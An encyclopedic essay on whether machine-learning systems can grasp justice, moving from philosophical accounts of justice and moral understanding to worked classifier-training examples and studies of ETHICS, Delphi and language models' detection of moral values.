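# Whether machine-learning systems can understand ethical concepts such as justice

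## What it would mean to understand justice

A machine-learning system is a program whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data rather than from hand-written rules. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such a system can understand an ethical concept such as justice. On the narrow-classification view, a system that learns statistically can only sort familiar kinds of cases under the words "just" and "unjust", and never grasps the concept. Opponents think that learning from data can produce such a grasp, or already has. The question became more important in practice when people began to bring moral problems to language models, the text-predicting networks behind chatbots.

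Opinion has shifted as the systems have changed. Burr and Keeling wrote *Building machines that learn and think about morality* when the most admired learning systems were networks that played video games. These networks needed hundreds of hours to master a game that most people could play reasonably well within minutes. Burr and Keeling agreed with the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and colleagues that the networks recognised patterns but did not build models of cause and effect. In 2022 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued, in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, that machines would have to grasp humanlike concepts of any kind before anyone could teach them ethical ones. By 2026 the philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, judged current systems probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. *Anthropomorphism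 in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that good answers in morally loaded situations do not show that a system has the understanding or concern that would normally ground a moral judgment. Both claims could be true, since a system might answer better than most people without having that understanding or concern. But Lazar also credits the models with some deep moral understanding, and whether he is right depends on what it means to understand justice.

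### The senses of justice

The Institutes of Justinian, a sixth-century codification of Roman law, defined justice as "the constant and perpetual will to render to each his due". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* treats this as the most plausible core definition and draws several features of justice from it. Justice concerns what individuals can claim, so people demand it rather than beg for it as they would for charity or forgiveness. It presupposes an agent who brings the situation about, which is why an early death from cancer is an injustice only metaphorically. It also excludes arbitrariness, since acting justly means treating two cases alike if they are alike in the relevant respects. That principle has little content until somebody settles which respects are relevant, and many disputes about justice are over that question.

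Distributive justice is about how to divide goods among several people who have claims on them. The usual criteria are equality, desert and need; Aristotle, for example, would have given scarce flutes to the best players. Corrective justice is about how one party should repair a wrong it has done to another. If Bill steals Alice's computer, he must give it back, even if Alice is richer than she deserves to be. It would not be enough for Charles, who is even richer and less deserving, to give Alice one of his own computers, because the duty to repair the wrong is Bill's. If Alice had lost the computer in a boating accident, she might have a claim on an insurance scheme, but nobody would have a duty of corrective justice to her.

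Procedural justice is about how people arrive at a result. A coin toss fairly decides which team starts a game, although neither team had a prior claim to start. The rule that whoever cuts a cake takes the last slice is instead fair because it leads to equal slices, which people can see are fair without knowing how they came about. A criminal trial also aims at a result that is right independently of the procedure, convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent, but it sometimes fails.

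Philosophers have tried to bring all this under one theory. Robert Nozick considered any distribution just if it came about through legitimate acquisition and voluntary transfer. John Rawls held that social and economic inequalities should work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. The encyclopedia's entry concludes that no unifying theory is likely to succeed. So neither a machine nor a person should have to hold the correct theory to count as understanding justice. Burr and Keeling allow for this by distinguishing reasoning that follows the correct ethical theory from impartial deliberation, and both from reasoning that simply uses moral concepts such as fairness, duty and blame.

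### The apple-pickers

Suppose Ana picks 40 kg of apples and Ben picks 20 kg, and a buyer pays them 90 euros for the lot. They could divide the money in proportion to the harvest, with 60 euros for Ana and 30 for Ben, or equally, with 45 euros each. The weights alone give no reason to prefer either division, but small additions to the story can make one fairer than the other.

| Added fact | Consideration | Ana | Ben |
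|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else distinguishes them, and they go by weight | Work, measured in kilograms | 60 | 30 |
| Both worked the same eight hours | Work, measured in time | 45 | 45 |
| They agreed that morning to go halves | Promise | 45 | 45 |
| Ben has no other money and must buy medicine for 40 euros tonight | Need | 50 | 40 |
| They go by weight, but Ana carelessly broke Ben's basket, worth 6 euros | Fault | 54 | 36 |
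| Ana makes two piles of money and Ben chooses first | Procedure | 45 | 45 |

"Work" can also be measured in different ways. If Ben picked only 20 kg because Ana had hidden the only ladder, that amount is no longer a good measure of what he deserves. The promise matters for a different reason. A free agreement can itself be a basis for distribution, one of several listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice*, and it settles the shares regardless of how much each person picked. In the case of the broken basket, two senses of justice apply in turn. A distributive rule gives 60 and 30, and a corrective rule then moves 6 euros from Ana to Ben. She would owe him those 6 euros under any division, just as Bill owes Alice her computer however rich she is.

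The requirement to treat like cases alike applies once Ana and Ben work a second Saturday. Suppose that last week Ben picked 40 kg and Ana picked 20, and Ana insisted on splitting the pay equally. If she picks 40 kg this week and asks for 60 euros instead of half, she has to point to a relevant difference between the two weeks. The fact that she is now the one who picked more doesn't count as one.

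The considerations can also conflict. Ana and Ben may have agreed to go by weight before Ben learned that he needed the medicine. Sensible people will then disagree about how to divide the 90 euros, and someone who chooses 60 and 30 may understand justice just as well as someone who chooses 50 and 40.

### Thin and thick terms

"Good", "right" and "wrong" are thin ethical terms, which evaluate an act but give very little information about it. "Cruel", "selfish" and "tactful" are thick, because they describe as well as evaluate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that a bad act can be selfish only if the agent put herself ahead of others to some degree. Bernard Williams, who introduced the labels in 1985, described thick concepts as world-guided, because whether they apply depends on how things are, and action-guiding, because when they apply they often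 give somebody a reason to act.

"Unjust" both describes and evaluates, but it is a less clear example than "cruel". Samuel Scheffler counted "just" and "fair" among the words that are hard to classify as thick or thin, since they describe more than "good" but less than "tactful", and suggested treating thickness as a matter of degree. The orchard example supports his view. Someone who calls Ana's 60 euros unjust tells a listener that somebody had a claim and did not get what was due, but not whether Ana broke a promise, ignored a need or stole.

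Philosophers disagree about how description and evaluation are connected in thick terms such as "rude". Philippa Foot argued that anyone who agrees that a remark causes offence by indicating lack of respect must also agree that it is rude, so a plain description can commit a speaker to an evaluation. Her critics reply that someone can consistently agree that a dance is an overt sexual display but refuse to condemn it as "lewd". Pekka Väyrynen goes further and holds that the evaluation is not part of what makes a sentence with a thick term true, but something speakers normally take for granted. If he is right, and if "unjust" works the same way, someone could know exactly which acts people call unjust and treat the disapproval as one more fact about how people talk. If Foot's side is right, that person would be missing part of what the word means.

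### Sorting, understanding, being moved and being responsible

People who ask whether a machine understands justice may have quite different abilities in mind. Suppose, in the orchard case, that Ana and Ben agreed on halves and Ana keeps 60 euros. The most basic ability would be to classify this case as unjust. Even classifying thousands of cases correctly would not show what the system bases its answers on. In Quanta Magazine, Mitchell describes a researcher who became suspicious of an image classifier's good results and found that it was not using the images. Files of different classes were stored in databases with slightly different access times, and the program classified each file by how long it took to open.

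Understanding why the case is unjust means recognizing that the agreement makes it so, and that the same 60 euros might have been unobjectionable without it. Philosophers make a related distinction between moral performance, giving answers that people judge acceptable, and moral competence, giving those answers because of the considerations that make them right.

Being able to explain an injustice is different from being moved by it. Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, imagines a hedge fund manager who plans to buy the rights to a badly needed medicine and raise its price steeply. The manager knows that this would be wrong and can explain why: he could not justify it to the people who would have to go without. But he does not count its wrongness as a reason against doing it. Dishaw compares him with a weak-willed manager who concludes that he should not raise the price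 and then does it anyway. The weak-willed manager fails only in motivation, but Dishaw argues that the first manager also fails to understand how the wrongness of an act bears on what to do. One could reply that he understands perfectly well and does not care. The comparison still shows that there is an easily overlooked step between explaining a wrong and being moved by it, which is the inference from "this is wrong" to "I should not do it".

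Lazar similarly distinguishes analytical competence, the ability to recognise and understand reasons, from practical competence, the disposition to act on them. Either can occur without the other, and his group has mostly studied the analytical kind. Some philosophers reject this separation and hold that understanding requires caring.

Moral agency is the capacity to act for moral reasons and to bear responsibility for what one does. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, divides it into two levels. An agent at the lower level can do wrong, which requires acting intentionally and having moral concepts. A lion has no moral concepts, so it does no wrong when it kills. An agent at the higher level can also deserve blame, which further requires responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding. Children, and Lennie in *Of Mice and Men*, can do wrong without being fully responsible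 for it.

Semler does not think any of this requires consciousness, but she thinks present AI systems lack the mental states that intentional action requires. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes a wider disagreement among philosophers. Some would accept any system as a moral agent if its functional organisation were complex enough, while others require consciousness, intentionality or the ability to act for reasons. Semler holds that responsibility presupposes understanding, but her account does not imply the converse. So showing that a language model cannot be blamed would not settle whether it understands what it writes about justice.

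### Moral understanding as a set of abilities

The philosopher Alison Hills gave an account of moral understanding in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that lends itself to testing. Let p be a moral claim and q the reason why it is true. In the orchard, p could be "it is unjust for Ana to keep 60 euros" and q "she and Ben agreed on halves". According to Hills, a person who understands why p can:

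1. follow somebody else's explanation of why p;
2. explain why p in her own words;
3. conclude from q that p, or that probably p;
4. conclude from a similar reason, q′, that a similar claim, p′, is true;
5. supply the right explanation, q, when told that p;
6. supply the right explanation, q′, when told that p′.

For example, q′ could be that two neighbours agreed to use a parking space on alternate days, and p′ that it is unjust for one of them to use it every day. Hills thinks each ability is necessary and suspects that together they may be enough, provided that p is true and q is the reason why.

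Hills's main example is about two women, Mary and Eleanor. Mary has thought for a long time about eating meat and tells Eleanor that it is wrong because modern farming is cruel. Eleanor believes her. If Mary is right, Eleanor now knows that eating meat is wrong and knows why, but she cannot say what follows for fish, or for farm animals kept in better conditions. Hills concludes that Eleanor has knowledge without understanding.

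Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, explains the case differently. On this account, Eleanor lacks understanding because she knows less than Mary. She has little idea of how farmers keep and slaughter animals, so she does not know what makes the farming cruel, and with enough such knowledge she would understand. Sliwa also finds Hills's list too narrow, because people can learn from experience why sexual harassment is wrong and yet be unable to put it into words. For Hills, understanding consists in the ability to explain a verdict and apply the explanation to new cases. Sliwa regards moral reasoning as one of several routes to moral knowledge, along with perception, first-hand experience and even testimony. Sliwa's account might therefore seem to allow that machines that reason badly could understand, though Semler doubts that Sliwa would credit understanding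 to something that could not reason about morality at all.

The requirement that p be true causes problems when the right answer is in doubt. Dishaw describes a journalist who is about to leave for a war zone and must decide whether to tell her parents. She weighs their sleepless nights against the wrong of lying and decides to lie, which Dishaw stipulates is the wrong decision. She cannot understand why lying is right, because it isn't, but she still understands a good deal about her situation. People who weigh Ben's medicine against the agreement and reach different verdicts also understand a good deal about that case, and a test that only counted matching verdicts would miss this. Lazar avoids such scoring for a similar reason. He does not assume that moral dilemmas have objectively right answers, since liberal democracies presuppose deep moral disagreement among citizens.

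Semler applied Hills's list of abilities to language models in January 2025 and concluded that the models only appear to have them, especially those involving explanations and new cases. Her evidence is now old. It came from models from 2023 and 2024, up to OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. Lazar's higher estimate is based on later systems.

### Having the concept

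Semler's lower level of agency already requires moral concepts, but philosophers disagree about what it is to have any concept. Most cognitive scientists take concepts to be mental representations, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on concepts describes as the default in the field. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says that people use concepts to organise information, make inferences and plan. That leaves open what makes a representation in a head, or in a computer, a representation of justice.

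On one account, having a concept depends on relations with the outside world. Rey (1998) explains in *Concepts* that people arguably have the concept of water because they interact in certain ways with H₂O and defer to experts in defining it. A child who knows no chemistry can still have the concept. Justice is a harder case for this account because it concerns dealings between people, such as promises, debts, shares and punishments, rather than a physical substance, and it is far from obvious who the experts would be.

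The other account is based on inference. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises a holist doctrine on which the content of a belief depends on its place among other beliefs. Someone with the concept of justice can infer from "they agreed on halves and Ana kept 60 euros" that "Ana owes Ben 15 euros", and then that "Ben may demand it". She will not draw the same conclusion from "Ben would like 15 euros". Semler mentions a test of this flexibility, the generality constraint: anyone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Likewise, anyone who can judge that Ana was unjust and Ben generous should be able to consider whether Ben was unjust and Ana generous.

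Language models look like better candidates for understanding justice on the inferential account, since text is full of inferences. Yet *Asymmetric Communication* uses an account of this kind to reach the opposite conclusion. People who talk to one another keep track of what each speaker is committed to and entitled to assert. A model's sentences enter that practice as things for people to assess, but the model doesn't keep track of anyone's commitments or entitlements. The disagreement is over whether understanding requires only drawing the right inferences or also being answerable for them. Some accounts are mixed, such as the two-factor theories that Rey describes, in which a concept has an internal component, which may help to explain how a person thinks, and an external one, which fixes what the concept applies to. A language model might then have the internal component of the concept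 of justice but lack the external one.

### How classifiers and language models learn

A classifier is a learned function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of labels, such as "just" or "unjust". Its makers start from cases that people have labelled and turn each case into numbers x₁, x₂ and so on: the kilograms that each person picked, the euros that each received, a 1 if they had agreed on halves and a 0 if not. A very simple classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and converts the sum into a probability:

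P(unjust) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b))

At first the weights are arbitrary. For each labelled case, the training program computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. If people labelled the case "unjust" and the classifier gave that label a probability of 0.3, the loss is about 1.20; at 0.9 it would be about 0.11. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and goes through the cases many times. Afterwards the makers test the classifier on labelled cases they held back. A deep neural network replaces the single sum with many layers of sums and simple non-linear steps, and may have billions of weights, but it is trained and tested in the same way. Nobody gives the program a reason for any label, and a fact that the makers left out of the numbers, such as the broken basket, cannot affect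 the result.

A language model's training begins without moral labels. Developers split a vast amount of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually follows, and training adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. A network that has picked up how agreements bear on fairness will be better at predicting what follows "they had agreed on halves, so it was unfair of Ana to keep".

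Further training turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers first train the network on examples of good answers. They then have people or other models rate the network's own answers, and adjust the weights to make highly rated answers more likely, a method called reinforcement learning. They use the same method on problems with checkable solutions, where the network learns to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also works from a written statement of principles, and Lazar suspects this is one reason its agents became useful so quickly. He considers it clear that models pick up some deep moral understanding from predicting text, and asks why they should learn good moral reasoning from material that contains so much bad reasoning. He considers it an open question whether the later training adds moral knowledge or draws out what the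 network had already learned from prediction.

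## Learning to label acts as just or unjust

The most direct way to teach a program about justice is to give it cases that people have already judged. Researchers have tried this with as few as 22 cases and with more than a million. Much of the support for the narrow-classification view comes from these systems and their mistakes.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants a classifier for the orchard. She describes various ways of dividing the 90 euros, asks people whether each is unjust, and records the answer as y, which is 1 for "unjust" and 0 for "not unjust". The classifier computes a probability p that the answer is 1. With only two labels, the loss has this form:

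L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

If y is 1, the second term is zero, and if y is 0, the first term is zero, so only the term for the label people chose counts.

Suppose the classifier receives only two facts: h is 1 if Ana and Ben agreed on halves, and s is 1 if Ana keeps 60 euros instead of 45. All weights start at zero, so p is 0.5 for every case. In the first case, Ana keeps 60 euros after agreeing on halves, and people call this unjust. The loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. The slope of the loss with respect to each weight is (p − y) times the input, which here is −0.5. With a step size of 1, the training program therefore raises both weights and the constant from 0 to 0.5. For the same case, p is now about 0.82 and the loss is about 0.20.

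In the next case Ana again keeps 60 euros, but there was no agreement and people see nothing unjust. The classifier gives "unjust" a probability of 0.73, because the only case it has learned from combined 60 euros with that label, and the loss is 1.31. The program lowers the weight on s and the constant to about −0.23 each and leaves the weight on h unchanged, since h was 0. The classifier also needs cases in which they agreed on halves, Ana keeps 45 euros and people see nothing unjust. At this point it would get such a case wrong, giving "unjust" a probability of 0.57. After many rounds with all three kinds of case, p rises above one half only when they agreed on halves and Ana keeps 60 euros.

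This classifier could not learn the more general rule that a division is unjust if it departs from what the two people agreed. Keeping 60 euros breaks an agreement to split the money equally but follows an agreement to divide it by weight. The classifier has only one coefficient for "60 euros", which cannot count towards "unjust" in the first case and against it in the second. A network with a layer of intermediate sums can learn the rule.

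The loss also determines what the classifier learns when labellers disagree. If seven out of ten call a division unjust, the average loss is lowest when p is exactly 0.7, at 0.61, compared with 1.39 for a classifier that is 99% confident of the majority's answer. A perfectly trained classifier would therefore predict the share of labellers who would call an act unjust.

Finally, the developer measures how often the classifier is right about cases she held back from training. These usually come from the same people and collection as the training cases. A high score then shows that the classifier can handle new cases similar to those it was trained on, but not how well it would handle other kinds.

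### Guarini's small networks

In 2006 the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained small neural networks to classify cases of killing and letting die. According to Wallach's *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* (2007), the training set had 22 cases. In one of them Jack kills Jill and innocent lives are saved, which Guarini labelled permissible. In another Jack kills Jill and makes a lot of money, which he labelled impermissible. Most cases also appeared with the names exchanged, which gave the network no basis for treating Jack differently from Jill.

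Particularists such as Jonathan Dancy think people can judge cases well without relying on principles, and Dancy had suggested that neural networks might help explain how. Guarini cast doubt on this suggestion in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, using simple recurrent networks, which take in a description piece by piece and carry forward a summary of what came before. He also studied how comparing cases that differ in one respect can lead someone to revise a classification, and concluded that particularists may underestimate the role of some principles.

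The networks are weak evidence about understanding. Nothing connected the input for "kills" with death, or with anything else outside the 22 cases. If Guarini had replaced "kills" with "greets" throughout and kept the labels, training would have gone just as well.

### ETHICS

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a much larger dataset, ETHICS, with more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain supplied the judgments. Several paid workers relabelled each example, and the researchers discarded examples with low agreement because they wanted clear cases rather than dilemmas. For instance, "I broke into a building" counts as wrong, although a firefighter might have a good reason to do it.

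About 27,000 of the examples concern justice. Some test impartiality. Workers described how a character usually treats someone, then wrote two reasonable and two unreasonable explanations for treating that person differently. In the orchard, Ana might usually split the money evenly with Ben, but not this week "because he stayed at home" (reasonable) or "because he wore a red hat" (unreasonable). Other examples test desert, with claims of the form "X deserves Y because of Z". Workers again wrote two reasonable and two unreasonable versions, which differ by only a few words. A claim counts as reasonable if an impartial observer could see why an ordinary person would make it in typical circumstances.

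The labels in the justice examples apply to reasons rather than acts, so the examples come closer to Hills's account of moral understanding than a list of just and unjust acts would. They test which differences between people a model accepts as justifying a difference in treatment. But the model only has to accept or reject a reason that somebody else has written, whereas Hills also requires the ability to supply one.

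Hendrycks and colleagues gave a model credit only if it classified every example in a related group correctly. With four examples in a group, random guessing gets a whole group right about 6.3% of the time (1/2⁴). They used an ordinary test set and a hard one, from which they had removed many examples that a model could classify from superficial cues in the wording.

| Model | Justice, ordinary test (%) | Justice, hard test (%) |
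|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Word averaging, which ignores word order | 10.3 | 6.6 |
| GPT-3, given a few examples in its prompt | 15.2 | 11.9 |
| BERT-base | 26.0 | 7.6 |
| BERT-large | 32.7 | 11.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 56.7 | 38.0 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 59.9 | 38.2 |

The last four are language models that the researchers trained further on about 21,800 labelled justice examples. If mistakes within a group were independent, ALBERT's scores would mean that it labelled about 88% of individual examples correctly on the ordinary test and 79% on the hard one. BERT-base fell almost to the level of guessing on the hard test, which suggests that it had relied heavily on wording. But the filtering removed cases that models found easy, so some drop was to be expected.

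The learning was uneven in other parts of the study. RoBERTa-large, trained to rate how pleasant situations are, rated winning $100,000 above winning $101,000, and "My cup is half full" above "My cup is half empty". Models were poor at distinguishing cases that divide people from cases on which they agree. The best of three models scored 69%, where chance is 50%.

These scores date from 2020 and don't show what current models can do. A high score from a current model would also be hard to interpret, because the dataset has been public since 2020 and the model may have been trained on its examples and answers. Researchers still use the design. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart, has 5,276 examples on desert and 5,260 on impartiality, and it also leaves out cases on which the labellers were split.

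### Delphi

Delphi, a system from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, answers questions about everyday conduct in a few words. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) introduced it along with a public website that received over four million queries. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reported further tests.

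Jiang and colleagues built Delphi from UNICORN, an 11-billion-parameter language model already trained on common-sense questions. They trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million moral judgments from existing datasets, including the short everyday scenarios in ETHICS. Most of the people who made the judgments were educated, white Americans. For each situation, Delphi produces a class (positive, discretionary or negative) and a short phrase. It labels killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong.

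Paid human judges rated 92.8% of Delphi's answers correct on 1,000 unseen examples from the Norm Bank, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3 and 79.5% for GPT-4. Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training is not enough and that developers need to teach moral judgment explicitly. However, the comparison favours Delphi because it was trained on other examples from the Norm Bank. GPT-3's score rose to 82.8% when its prompt included 30 examples, without any change to its weights, so much of its original shortfall may have come from unfamiliarity with the task.

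Another experiment supports the same conclusion. Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of the examples, fewer than two thousand judgments, compared with 93.2% after training on all of them. It could hardly have learned about bears, lawnmowers, funerals and unpaid debts from so few labels. Most of the relevant knowledge must have been in the language model already, and it learned from the labels how to express that knowledge as a verdict.

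The researchers also wrote 259 situations in which added context changes the judgment. Delphi's answers always shifted in the same direction as people's, and in 74.5% of cases the size of the shift also matched. This is better evidence of generalization than the Norm Bank score, because the situations came from outside the Norm Bank. But they are variations on simple everyday acts, which are also what the Norm Bank mostly contains.

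### Delphi's errors

Delphi makes some mistakes that people rarely make. It misjudged "performing genocide if it creates jobs", apparently because the pleasant ending outweighed the rest. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the researchers as saying that Delphi struggled with unlawful acts, and that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light. Visitors to the website found other mistakes. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can’t Buy You Morality*, Delphi considered it okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, and wasteful only at $15 billion.

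Delphi also made mistakes about people's rights. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 descriptions of people, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them overall, but 6.07% of those that described people by their economic position. The overall figure fell to 0.2% when the researchers wrote "should have the right" instead of "have the right", so Delphi may have treated many of the original statements as descriptions of how the world is. Even with the second wording, it rejected some rights for homeless people and North Koreans. It also labelled eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there find it offensive.

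The researchers tried to fix Delphi in two ways. First, they retrained it with about 200,000 new answers to questions the public version had handled badly, which reduced the human-rights errors from 1.3% to 0.7%. They also built a hybrid program that breaks a situation into parts, gets Delphi's verdict on each part, and adds verdicts from ten written moral rules such as "do not kill". The program then looks for the overall verdict that leaves the fewest contradictions. For "mass genocide for greater good", the rule against killing and Delphi's negative verdict on "mass genocide" outweigh its positive verdict on "achieve a greater good". The hybrid did 3.7% better on deliberately provocative questions and 2.0% worse on the Norm Bank.

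### Mimicking the labellers

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that better data would not fix Delphi's problems, because a model that minimises its training loss can at best reproduce the answers that a poll of the people who supplied the judgments would have produced at the time. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), an earlier version of the critique, also argued that one could not reasonably expect such a model to learn a generalizable sense of ethics.

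Talat and colleagues deny that morality has answers that somebody can check. The weight of an ox can be checked, and at a famous contest to guess one, the mean of the guesses was very close to the truth. Averaging moral judgments could instead reproduce a common prejudice. Prejudice against Roma is the majority view in parts of Europe, and a model trained on judgments collected there could inherit it. Talat and colleagues think people work out ethics by arguing with accepted opinion, as the opponents of slavery did. Returning the average verdict adds nothing to that argument, and nobody is answerable for what the model outputs.

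They also object to the data. Delphi labels drinking soy milk "bad" for someone with a soy allergy, which is medical advice, and its output that Mormons shouldn't drink coffee is a religious rule. The situations are short written descriptions with little context, and people sometimes resolve a dilemma differently when they act it out in virtual reality than when they read about it. Nobody knows what a representative sample of moral situations would look like.

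Jiang and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They present Delphi as a description of certain people's judgments and say it is not ready to guide decisions. Talat and colleagues reply that any system that issues moral judgments sets norms, whatever its makers intend. Jiang and colleagues also compare their method to a procedure that John Rawls outlined in 1951, in which a philosopher looks for patterns in many people's judgments of particular cases. Rawls later held that principles of justice must also be able to correct those judgments, and the hybrid program is a first attempt to let them do so.

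The argument from the loss is right that training on labels does not reward a model for departing from its labellers' judgments, even prejudiced ones, but this does not show that the model lacks the concept of justice. To predict how people would judge new situations, a model has to respond to whatever they respond to, including promises, needs and faults. A person could make such predictions because she understood justice. Delphi's answer about genocide and jobs also failed to match the views of its labellers, most of whom would have given the opposite answer. Its bias against poor people, however, may accurately reflect the bias of the people it learned from. Predicting people's judgments more accurately would correct the answer about genocide but could preserve the bias.

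### General models without task training

Current language models can identify the moral values a text expresses without being trained for the task. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, tested Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick on more than 100,000 tweets, Reddit comments and passages from news stories. Nearly 700 people had marked which of five moral values the texts expressed: care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity. For example, "Everyone deserves equal access to healthcare regardless of income" expresses fairness. The models received a short instruction and one text at a time, with no labelled examples.

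Annotators often disagreed, and Skorski and Landowska did not simply side with the majority. They used a Bayesian model that estimates two things together: how likely each text is to express a value, and how often each annotator misses the value or sees it where it is absent. Suppose a fifth of all texts express fairness, and two annotators each mark 60% of those texts and 5% of the others. If one marks a text and the other does not, the two possibilities have these weights:

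- fairness present: 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.048
- fairness absent: 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.038

The probability that the text expresses fairness is then 0.048 / (0.048 + 0.038), or about 56%. A mark is stronger evidence than a blank here because these annotators miss fairness much more often than they mark it when it is absent.

The researchers treated each language model as one more annotator and ranked it among the people by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share correct among texts that express the value and among texts that do not. The models typically ranked in the top quarter. On average, they missed 19.4% of the moral content, compared with 52.7% for the human annotators, but had a higher false alarm rate, 16.1% compared with 10.1%.

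The models' average accuracy was lowest, at 80.0%, on fairness, the value closest to justice. The table gives each model's balanced accuracy on fairness, with its percentile among the annotators in brackets.

| Texts | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 4 Maverick | Average annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 82% (71) | 81% (71) | 83% (71) | 75% |
| News | 83% (91) | 82% (85) | 84% (88) | 64% |
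| Reddit comments | 80% (86) | 73% (43) | 72% (43) | 75% |

On the Reddit comments, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick ranked below the median annotator. But only six people labelled those comments, so ranking above or below a single annotator changes a model's percentile substantially. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 12.3% of the appeals to fairness in these comments, while the annotators missed 40.9%. However, it incorrectly labelled 27.2% of the comments that did not express fairness as expressing it, compared with 9.4% for the annotators.

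How much this counts in the models' favor depends on how readily one should attribute moral content to a text. Under the Bayesian model, an annotator who marks only explicit appeals to fairness will seem to miss many cases, though she may just be applying a stricter standard. Skorski and Landowska had an independent expert review a selection of posts in which the models had found much more moral content than people had, and the expert agreed with the models in most cases.

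Detecting an appeal to fairness is also easier than judging what is fair. A reader can see that a speech appeals to fairness and still think its proposal is unjust. The study does show that models can recognise a moral category in three very different kinds of writing without training on labels made for the task. Newer models than the three in the study are now in use, and tests from 2025 and 2026 check whether models respond to the right reasons.

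### The narrow-classification view

*Can we program or train robots to be good?* (Sharkey, 2017) reviewed the working systems of the time. One robot could stop others from rolling into a hole, but hesitated when two needed saving at once. A medical program learned from examples when a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal of treatment. A simulated agent learned from stories to obtain medicine without stealing it. Each could handle only one type of situation, and Sharkey found no good evidence that anyone could extend the methods to moral judgment in general. A robot that looks after children would need to understand the social situation to decide when to praise or restrain them. She also thought it relevant that robots have no living bodies and so feel neither pain nor concern for others.

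Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing, gives a more general argument in Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*. He distinguishes reckoning, the manipulation of representations, from judgment, which is answerable to the world they represent. If a coffee cup seemed to leap into the air, he would suspect that he had blinked or that somebody had knocked the desk, because he knows that cups do not do that. A system with judgment must likewise be able to reject its own way of describing things when it does not fit the world. It must also have something at stake and care about getting things right. Smith thinks that neither hand-written rules nor machine learning provides judgment, and that faster processors and more data will not change that.

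Melanie Mitchell wrote in Quanta Magazine in 2022 that training language models on crowdsourced ethical judgments had not been particularly useful in getting machines to reason about real situations. She noted that even a concept like truthfulness depends on context, since people want an assistant to be truthful but also to protect privacy and avoid insults. She also doubted that anyone can add values to a machine that is already intelligent, because human values develop through a social and cultural upbringing.

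The three writers have different aims, and none of them sets out the whole narrow-classification view. Together, their arguments suggest the following version:

1. A system that learns statistically learns to reproduce the answers that people gave to a set of examples.
2. What it learns is reliable only for cases of the kind it was trained on.
3. Cases of justice are open-ended, because a new case can turn on a fact that mattered in none of the earlier ones.
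4. To judge such cases, a system needs humanlike concepts and an understanding of social situations, which statistical learning does not provide.
5. Grasping an ethical concept also requires being answerable to the world and having something at stake, which statistical learning does not provide either.
6. Therefore, such a system can sort familiar kinds of cases under the word "just" but never grasps the concept.

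Premises 1 to 4 form one argument for the conclusion, and premise 5 is enough for another.

Premise 1 fits Guarini's networks almost perfectly, because they learned only from labelled cases. It fits Delphi less well, because a few labels were enough to draw out knowledge that the underlying model had gained elsewhere. Current language models do most of their learning without moral labels. The premise could be restated to say that these models reproduce what people write, but that covers much more than sorting, because people write explanations, objections and changes of mind as well as verdicts. Training on problems with checkable solutions also goes beyond reproducing what people write, because it rewards correct answers even if no person wrote them.

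Premise 2 depended most on systems built for one task. The robot that guarded a hole could do nothing else, and the medical program covered only refusals of treatment. Language models answer questions about orchards, hospitals and wars without separate training for each, and Skorski and Landowska's results show the same breadth in a controlled test. A weaker version of the premise still applies. Even a model trained on a vast amount of text may do worse with situations unlike anything in it, and may reach familiar verdicts from the wrong features. But each model has to be tested for these failures, which can no longer be inferred from the fact that it learned statistically.

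Premise 3 is about justice, so changes in technology don't affect it. It is plausible because many facts can change which division of the orchard is fair. But it limits what a system can learn only if new cases have too little in common with old ones, and philosophers disagree about whether that is so.

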